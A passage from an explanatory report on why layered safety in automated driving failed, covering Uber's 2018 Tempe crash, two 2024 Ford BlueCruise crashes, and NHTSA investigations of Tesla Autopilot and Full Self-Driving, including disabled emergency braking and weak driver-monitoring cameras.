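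Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Uber also limited its software's braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining. If the software had started braking at once under both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, assuming she was in the same place. If it could have applied the maximum immediately, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph.

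No alarm sounded when the delay began, so the design relied on the operator to notice the emergency unaided. An operator who expected the software to brake would have learned otherwise only when the alarm sounded, 0.2 seconds before impact. The delay was meant to give the operator time to act, but an operator who had come to trust the software had reason to wait for it to brake.

Darkness doesn't explain the operator's failure. The road had street lighting. When police re-enacted the scene four nights later, an officer driving towards a colleague in dark clothes could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her. The NTSB allowed for this by assuming that even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car left a bend,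 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The car would then still have been about 36 metres away, somewhat more than it needed to stop.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

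### Why neither automatic brake worked

The car could brake by itself using either Uber's software or Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and Uber restricted the two for different reasons. Uber told investigators that it had delayed its software's emergency braking because it feared false alarms. These were probably a bigger problem than in an ordinary car because the software was still under development.

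Volvo's AEB was off because Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system. Uber had fitted radars that used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake computer also had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent it commands. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Volvo gave Uber access to Volvo's own systems so that they would switch off automatically when Uber's software took over.

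All of Volvo's systems remained active when a person drove, so the operator would have had AEB as a backup if she had been driving the car herself that night. Handing the driving to Uber's software made her a monitor and also switched off AEB. The car therefore completely lost the older arrangement, in which software backs up the driver, although having a person back up the software did not require this.

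The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's warning and braking systems without replacing their full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and made testing on public roads riskier. It also found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. For example, Volvo's AEB would brake to reduce the force of a crash it couldn't prevent, but Uber's software would not.

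### Twenty simulated crossings

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems switched on, running 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and the angle of her path. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no action from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

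The warning alone might have been enough, because the operator would have had a little over a second to begin braking hard even if she had looked up only when it sounded.

These results support the idea of an independent backup in one important way. Volvo's AEB had its own radar, camera and software, and did not rely on Uber's classifications. Neither changes in Uber's classification of Herzberg nor the operator's phone use would therefore have affected it.

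Volvo's system might still have made an error of its own because the same scene was hard for it too. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side at night, has an unusual outline that might confuse any software trained mainly on pedestrians and cyclists. Knight and Leveson's students made coincident mistakes for this kind of reason, without sharing any code. The possibility is also serious because AEB generally performs poorly with pedestrians after dark.

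Volvo assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked ideally. The simulated car detected Herzberg at 50 metres, as soon as she was fully within range of the radar and in the camera's view. The simulation therefore tested only whether the system would have braked early enough once it had recognised her, and can't rule out that the system would have failed to recognise her at all.

The final report contains two reasons to think the simulation results were optimistic. First, Herzberg becomes visible in the recordings from the car's forward-facing cameras about two seconds before impact, half a second later than the simulated detection. However, the recordings may show less than Volvo's camera would have picked up, and a half-second delay would still have left time for the simulated braking to start 1.4 seconds before impact. Second, the NTSB lists 28 mph as the most Volvo's system could slow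 the car before hitting a pedestrian, and 30 mph before hitting a cyclist. In the simulation, the car slowed from about 43 mph to less than 10, a reduction of more than 33 mph.

Volvo also had an interest in showing that its brake would have worked. The three-person group that produced the technical report on the car's automation included a senior Volvo technical adviser and Uber's chief of staff for self-driving, along with an NTSB investigator. Company staff know the systems best, but their involvement makes outside tests more valuable.

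Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, on a closed course and at the speed of the Tempe car. The car avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. This is better evidence about recognition than the simulation, because real sensors had to detect the dummy. However, NTSB's summary gives neither the number of runs nor the lighting. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. Travelling at up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the car in Tempe, the S90 avoided an adult dummy crossing its path.

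The tests make it likely that Volvo's AEB would have prevented Herzberg's death or at least made the impact much milder. But all 20 tests were versions of one crossing that Volvo chose, not a sample of the hazards that Uber's software mishandled, so the three failures (15%) don't measure how often AEB would fail as a backup for such software in general.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with Volvo's warning and emergency braking active while Uber's own software drove. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency to prevent interference, and had worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command the brakes. The incompatibility that had justified switching off Volvo's emergency braking therefore took about nine months to fix.

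Uber also removed the one-second delay, let its software brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber replayed the Tempe crash with a newer version of its software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

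The company said the changes had not caused more false alarms. But by then its cars were restricted to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car can wait much longer before braking than at 45 mph, so the result is weak evidence of whether the delay had been preventing needless stops at the speeds Uber drove in Tempe.

Uber also put a second operator back in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB noted that the second operator had also helped watch the road, and that having someone else there had reminded the first of her job. Still, two people with the same training in the same car are unlikely to make errors independently.

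### Do trained operators do better?

The case of Uber's operator counts against the reply to the layered-defence argument that professionals trained and paid to watch would be reliable, even if ordinary drivers are not. Her training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course with motorised dummies, some of them simulating jaywalking pedestrians, almost exactly the hazard she later missed. She had driven the Tempe route 73 times with the software in control, and had received an award for her performance at the end of 2017.

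Uber did not supervise her as carefully as it had trained her. It had a camera pointed at every operator but seldom checked the video, usually only after someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's few checks identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, and most of the video went unwatched, so 18 is a minimum. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

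The rest of the fleet's record looks better. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by damaged it. In another, the test car hit a bent post in a cycle lane. In the last, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, which was probably a milder crash than the one avoided. The operators' miss rate can't be calculated from this list, because it leaves out the distance driven and the number of software errors they corrected.

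The figures usually quoted for Waymo don't measure operators either. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, which reposts an article from the electric-car site Electrek, cites 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 127 million miles. Nobody was at the wheel for those miles, so they are evidence about software without a human backup and can't show how much Waymo's operators contributed when it still used them.

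### Tesla's monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a trained safety monitor in each car. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* says the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a monitor behind the wheel in two crashes. A monitor in the passenger seat can't reach the brake pedal, and so is a weaker backup than Uber's operator was meant to be.

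Tesla's robotaxi service had reported 14 crashes by mid-January 2026. SoylentNews estimates that it had driven about 800,000 miles by then, extrapolating from a mileage figure in Tesla's earnings report. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, while Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Gioino (2026) bases the claim in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* on this comparison. Allowing for chance, the service's true rate would be between one crash per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000, so bad luck alone can't explain the difference.

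The larger doubt is that the two rates may not count the same things. Robotaxi operators have to report minor contacts that few human drivers would report. Tesla's robotaxis had 43 reports by November 2026, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Some of the crashes were plainly not the robotaxi's fault. In one narrative published by EVWire, another car rear-ended a Tesla waiting to turn left.

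Even an accurate crash rate would not measure how well the monitors perform, because it leaves out the crashes they prevented. If the software had caused all 14 crashes, then without monitors it might crash once every 57,000 miles if they had been preventing none, or once every 5,700 miles if they had been preventing nine out of ten.

Redaction made the reports even less useful. Tesla at first withheld every description of what had happened as confidential business information, and Jacobs points out that this made it hard to separate software errors from late human intervention. Electrek (2026) reports that in May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes reported up to March, and that a monitor had been present in every crash. The narratives help establish how individual crashes happened, but they contain no count of successful interventions.

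Tesla's claims about its cars without monitors are weak evidence that the cars did better once the monitors had gone. In July 2026 the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, says that by mid-October Tesla was reporting 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury, a figure that left out the miles driven with monitors. But an incident that isn't "notable" may still be a reportable crash, the software had changed since 2025, and Tesla had good reason to remove monitors first from the places where the software worked best.

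Tesla also uses remote operators, who can take control when a car gets stuck. By September 2026 they had been driving in five reported crashes, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. One drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators step in, so the crash rate per intervention is unknown. They also face unusually difficult situations, because they take over where the software couldn't cope, such as in the gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. Some of these situations are hard for a person too, especially one who sees them only on a screen. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had not used this kind of remote driving. Its remote staff advise the software, which can reject their suggestions.

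## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: two drivers and two systems that did not brake

In Tempe, the car's own AEB might have saved Elaine Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software drove. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with AEB switched on hit stationary cars in separate crashes, killing three people. Both were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Each car had BlueCruise as its primary protection and the driver and AEB as backups, but none of the three braked or steered before either impact.

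The crashes happened eight days apart, and investigators examined them together in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

### Two stopped cars at night

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, the first Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane, for reasons investigators couldn't establish. The Ford hit it, and the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had been following directions to a charging station, which were displayed on the car's central screen.

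At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the second Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of his car. The NTSB estimates that the Mach-E's driver had about twice the blood alcohol level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. An image from the driver-monitoring camera shows her holding what was probably a phone.

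### Cruise control that ignored stationary cars

BlueCruise combines lane-keeping steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver chooses and slows for traffic ahead. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told investigators that the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, especially at long range, and that unnecessary sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic.

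At the speeds of these two crashes, BlueCruise would not have slowed for the stationary cars even if its sensors had detected them perfectly. Speeding explains the failure to slow only in the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver would still have been driving faster than 65 mph at the speed limit, and Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph.

The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph restriction, and drivers would have had trouble discovering it from experience. Cars at the back of a queue are often still slowing when the next car approaches, so the sensors register them as moving and the cruise control brakes. Drivers who see BlueCruise stop behind these cars cannot tell from that how it responds to cars that were already stationary when it first detected them.

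### Why AEB did not brake either

AEB has no such cut-off at 65 mph. According to the manual, it can detect vehicles ahead at any speed the Mach-E can reach, though detection is limited at night. But AEB relies on the same single forward camera and front radars as the driving software. It combines their readings into a confidence score from 0 to 5 and brakes only at 5.

The San Antonio car's BlueCruise computer saved no data from the crash, so what its sensors detected is unknown. The Philadelphia car's computer recorded the last two seconds.

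| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Combined radar and camera reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, well to the right |
| 1.8 | 57 m | The same |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | 13 m | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 m | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0 | 0 m | Confidence still 0; the software has just requested a collision warning |

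The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the Elantra. The camera system never registered a threat, although a picture it saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres ahead and what looks like a person beside it. As in Tempe, the hazard was in the sensor data, but the software did not recognise it. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

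Even complete confidence at that point would have made little difference, because 0.4 seconds of full braking reduces a car's speed by less than 9 mph. A car travelling at 71 mph needs about 58 metres to stop, under the braking assumptions the NTSB uses elsewhere in its report. To stop in time, AEB would have had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact, when the software was still tracking the Genesis.

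Whether a car's camera and radar can back each other up depends on how the software combines them. Suppose that on a dark road the camera misses 20% of stopped cars and the radar misses 10%, independently. Software that brakes when either sensor detects a car would miss only 2%, while software that requires both to detect it would miss 28%, more than either sensor alone. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, however. If each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle on 1% of harmless approaches, also independently, braking on either report would cause a needless stop on about 2% of them, compared with 0.01% if both must agree. Ford's confidence score is more complicated, but it involves a similar trade-off.

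The conditions in Philadelphia made it especially unlikely that the camera and radar would agree. The camera had little light, the radar had a stationary target, and at high speed the software had to decide whether to brake from further away. Ford told investigators that, in conditions like those of the two crashes, it would not expect the current generation of AEB to be confident enough to brake. The Mach-E had performed well in consumer tests with stopped cars, but none of those tests exceeded 50 mph.

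Records from both cars show that AEB was enabled and that the software never requested braking. Drivers can switch off AEB while using hands-free BlueCruise (NTSB, 2026, press release), but these two had not. If a driver does switch it off, it turns back on automatically the next time the car is started.

### One layer where there seemed to be three

With three layers, the chance that all of them fail is

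P(all fail) = P(BlueCruise fails) × P(driver fails, given that BlueCruise failed) × P(AEB fails, given that both failed).

Suppose that BlueCruise fails to brake for 1 in 100 of the slow or stopped vehicles it meets, that drivers overlook 1 in 100 of those failures, and that AEB misses half of the hazards it faces. Multiplying these invented averages gives one crash for every 20,000 vehicles. But suppose the car is approaching, at 70 mph on a dark road, a vehicle that has been stationary all along. BlueCruise will not brake, because Ford designed it that way, and AEB will almost certainly miss the vehicle too if Ford is right about what AEB can do. The chance of a crash is then close to the driver's miss rate of 1 in 100.

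AEB was therefore not a third independent layer. It used the same sensors as the driving software, and Ford had limited when either system would brake, to avoid braking for a bridge or a sign. Separate sensors would not make the two fully independent if engineers still required very high certainty before braking. Volvo's AEB in Tempe had its own sensors and could have been a more independent check if it had been on.

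If the drivers had been driving the cars themselves, AEB would have had the same trouble recognising a stationary car at night, so a person who looked down at the wrong moment at 70 mph would probably have had no effective backup either. Supervised automation and manual driving both rely almost entirely on the person in these conditions. Which is safer therefore depends on whether people are more likely to overlook a stopped car when supervising than when driving.

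Speed also linked the driver's errors to the software's. Alcohol does not affect radar, but the Philadelphia driver had also let the car travel at over 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. At 45 mph, the restriction on the cruise control would not have applied, and the car would have been within the speed range in which the Mach-E had done well in tests. The NTSB concluded that AEB and the collision warning would have been more likely to help at that speed. Speeding therefore gave her less time to react and weakened both of the systems that might have braked for her.

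Evidence from ordinary driving does not suggest that partial automation adds much protection. An IIHS comparison cited by the NTSB found that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

### What the two drivers could have seen

The San Antonio driver was on a lit, straight road and would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at his speed. Bulb damage and police video suggest that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were on. Darkness therefore does not explain why he missed it. Light traffic made the situation harder, because drivers on an empty road don't expect to find a stopped car in their lane.

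The driver-monitoring computer recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. He spent four of them looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, which was never long enough to work out that the Honda wasn't moving.

The NTSB attributed this to distraction and overreliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the evidence of overreliance is less direct. People also look at navigation screens when they drive themselves, and investigators could not observe how this man behaved without BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from his repeated long glances and from signs that he understood the system and its limits. The inference is plausible, since someone who had to steer would have found it hard to look away so much without drifting out of the lane.

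In Philadelphia, the bend and crest of the road limited the view ahead, but a driver could see the Elantra from at least 160 metres away. That gave about five seconds to react at 71 mph and would have given nearly eight at 45 mph, though the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. Because the computer kept only two seconds of data, investigators could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB still judged that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

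It is harder to say how much the automation contributed to that crash. The NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction from overreliance on BlueCruise. Someone that drunk might have hit the Elantra unaided. But hands-free steering made it easier for her to hold up a phone, and it may have kept her in her lane when she could not have done so herself.

### How the driver camera failed to detect the problem

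The Mach-E has a camera on top of the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head. It is meant to keep the driver attentive enough to serve as a backup. In both crashes, the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

In San Antonio, the problem was how the system timed glances away from the road. It issued an alert when a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of as little as 0.2 seconds reset the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and ahead for 0.2 could spend 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

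Euro NCAP sets stricter requirements for cars that seek its top ratings.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Counted once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Forward look needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

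The San Antonio driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Those two looks alone would have reached Euro NCAP's ten-second total by the second alert, but an extra warning then would have added little because the car was already sounding one. The longer reset would have mattered more, because none of his forward glances in the last five seconds came close to two seconds, and a system following the European rule would have had reason to keep treating him as distracted.

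He had apparently responded to both alerts by looking up, which was all the system required. Tesla drivers in the IIHS and MIT study had similarly learned to satisfy their car's sensor by nudging the wheel. A driver can respond to an alert by looking briefly at the road without taking in what is there.

The camera in the Philadelphia car failed because it estimated the direction of the driver's gaze but could not determine what she was looking at. Investigators tested this in November 2024 with a stationary Mach-E and a man sitting in the position shown in the picture from the crash. He held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, just outside the camera's view. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded his looks at the phone as looks through the windscreen. It correctly classified most of his looks at markers just below the windscreen.

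The test used only one person, three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that the driver could have used a phone in this way without getting an alert, but not that she did. Investigators never obtained her phone, and her call records show only that she was not talking or texting at the time. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, she had received an alert for looking away.

Ford did not design the camera to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The Mach-E has a separate feature that checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but works only when the driver is steering. Letting the software drive therefore removes one of the car's ways of detecting an unfit driver, just when that driver becomes the software's backup.

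Better rules for driver-monitoring cameras already exist. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. IIHS tests whether cars detect a driver holding an object like a phone. Even a perfect eye tracker would miss some failures, because some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

The cars in these crashes also had relatively strong safeguards by industry standards. The NTSB described Ford's use of a camera as an improvement over relying only on a steering-wheel sensor, and approved of Ford's decision to restrict hands-free driving to mapped motorways.

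### The drivers just ahead

In both places, another driver had avoided the stopped cars moments earlier. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control quickly changed lanes to get around the Honda. She estimated that the crash came 5 to 15 seconds later. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Genesis got around the Elantra but then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

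These cases are consistent with people responding better when they are driving, but they are too few and too different to measure the effect. Investigators knew little about the Genesis driver's speed or attentiveness, and they did not know how many other drivers had passed or nearly hit the stopped cars. The two Ford drivers also differed from the drivers ahead in more than their use of automation, most obviously in Philadelphia, where the Ford driver was drunk. The Genesis driver's loss of control also shows that noticing a hazard late can lead to a different crash.

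### What braking from 146 feet would have done

The federal AEB standard, FMVSS 127, will require cars to stop for a stationary vehicle from 62 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that a car would have to start braking 146 feet (45 metres) away to do this. If a car travelling at 74 mph braked equally hard from the same distance, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. The NTSB report cites a study of crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

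This estimate is of what a future system might achieve, not what the San Antonio car could have done. It assumes that AEB would recognise the Honda from 45 metres away at 74 mph, which is difficult for current systems. Above 62 mph, the standard does not specify how much AEB must slow the car. The injury figures are also less relevant to Philadelphia, because one victim was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car, and an impact at 39 mph could easily have killed them both.

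At the 45 mph speed limit in Philadelphia, the standard would have required the car to avoid hitting the Elantra. Carmakers do not yet have to meet the standard.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB made two new recommendations to Ford, three to NHTSA and one to the Department of Transportation. It asked Ford to make the driver camera count repeated short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and alert drivers soon enough to keep their glances away from the road short. It also asked NHTSA to require such cameras in all new cars with partial automation. These changes might have helped in both crashes, but the Philadelphia driver was also drunk, and an alert would not have changed that. To address drunk driving, the NTSB repeated an earlier call for systems that detect alcohol and limit or prevent driving.

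The NTSB also said Ford should keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. AEB was already on in both crashes, so requiring it would not have changed either outcome. Restricting speed would have been more useful in Philadelphia. The car had an optional feature that adjusts cruise speed to road signs, but the driver was going too fast for it to have been active. Even with it on, Ford let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so the car could still have been doing 65 mph in the roadworks.

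The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can handle. Hands-free driving at 80 mph would be hard to justify in a car whose cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph and whose AEB probably can't recognise them at night. But guidelines are voluntary, and the NTSB did not recommend that AEB have sensors separate from those of the driving software.

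During the investigation, Ford said it believed its approach to the risk of false braking was consistent with the rest of the industry. If so, other makes of car may have the same gap. Both recommendations to Ford apply to new vehicles, so following them might not change cars already on the road.

The remaining proposals concern crash data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439. Most of Tesla's reports came from crash data that its cars send to the company automatically, so we can't use these totals to rank the two systems. Federal records may be missing even serious crashes in which both the driver and the software failed.

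The NTSB wants cars to notify manufacturers of such crashes and to record what the automation was doing. NHTSA had planned to consider expanding the recording requirements but dropped the idea in 2025. The NTSB classified NHTSA's response to the new recording recommendation as unacceptable in the same report that made the recommendation.

It also encouraged designs that keep people involved in driving instead of checking on them afterwards. It cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering, although this made the system hold the lane less precisely. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections without switching it off, but neither driver was doing so before the crash. The benefit is also limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, so Ford would have to give up the hands-free feature it sells by subscription.

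## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: inattention and poor visibility as separate causes

Both Ford crashes happened at night, and neither driver was watching the road properly, so it is hard to say how much darkness and inattention each contributed. The difference matters because a driver looking at a phone could catch the software's error by looking up, but a driver in thick fog may not see a stopped car even when looking straight ahead.

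Tesla's record helps to separate inattention from poor visibility as causes of crashes, because federal investigators have examined crashes of both kinds. The evidence on inattention comes from Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which is meant mainly for motorways. The evidence on visibility comes from Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles junctions and city streets. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation that the driver has to supervise.

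### A white trailer against a bright sky

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S was travelling east near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car passed under the trailer, killing him.

Tesla's first public explanation was that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. If that were right, the same low contrast would have hidden the trailer from both the camera and the driver, and even an attentive driver might have hit it.

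NHTSA, however, calculated that the lorry should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at his speed. Stopping from 74 mph on a dry road takes about 61 metres, so he had roughly five seconds to notice the lorry and start braking. He was also driving east in the late afternoon, so the sun was behind him.

The NTSB found that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash, so the light did not stop Brown from acting. It blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The car had no camera facing the driver, so nobody knows where he was looking. He may have seen the lorry and expected the car to brake, as some drivers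 in Volvo's track experiments did when they saw an obstacle.

The car's AEB did not brake because its designers had not built it for crossing traffic. NHTSA noted that the industry's systems up to model year 2016 were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and could not reliably handle other kinds. Their cameras mostly recognised vehicles from behind. Radar measures speed only along the line between the car and the object. A lorry crossing at a right angle has almost no speed of its own along that line, so radar shows it approaching at the same speed as a bridge or a sign. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at the time that the radar ignored objects resembling overhead signs to avoid false braking.

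Brown and the software therefore failed for unrelated reasons. An attentive driver would have been a good backup for software that couldn't recognise a crossing lorry, because people easily recognise a lorry from the side.

### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA later examined many more Autopilot crashes in investigation EA22-002, which began in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. When the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024).

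NHTSA started with 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data. In 256 of the remaining 467, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 211, which are more relevant here, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for five seconds or more in 59 of these crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. NHTSA could time the hazard only where a crash had left enough data, so 59 is a minimum.

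Parked emergency vehicles show especially clearly how the driver's weaknesses differ from the software's. The software had trouble with these vehicles, but a fire engine with flashing lights is one of the easiest things on a road for a person to notice. In the emergency-vehicle crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, so an attentive driver should have been an excellent backup. The crashes happened anyway, which shows that a driver's ability to see what the software misses is not enough if the driver has stopped watching.

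Many of these drivers may have been doing everything the car required of them. Klender, who covers Tesla for the news site Teslarati, quotes NHTSA's view that drivers "may be compliant with the driver engagement strategy as designed". Tesla strengthened its attention checks in a 2023 recall, and NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the changes were enough. That investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Reuters (2026).

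Like other crash reports, these 59 don't show how often supervising drivers miss a visible hazard. They also don't show that Autopilot made such crashes more common, since people hit visible obstacles without it too. The investigators concentrated on drivers. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Krisher that they had not examined why the cars failed to detect the emergency vehicles.

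### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of FSD focuses more on what the software can detect. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

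FSD uses cameras to detect what is ahead, and a separate part of the software is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes reviewed, this software either did not recognise the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

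Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. It believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

The public documents do not show what the nine drivers could see. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for intervening (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). That statement does not address how well the drivers could see. In some of the crashes, a driver may have had a clear view of something that glare hid from the camera. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*,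 2026), which makes it harder for outsiders to find out.

The letter contains 24 requests. In one, NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and hand over control. In another, it asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also requests details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether they caused the software to miss more real hazards. AEB brakes late because of the same trade-off between false braking and missed hazards.

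Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. As far as the public record shows, NHTSA has neither ordered a recall nor closed the case.

### Why eyes and cameras fail together

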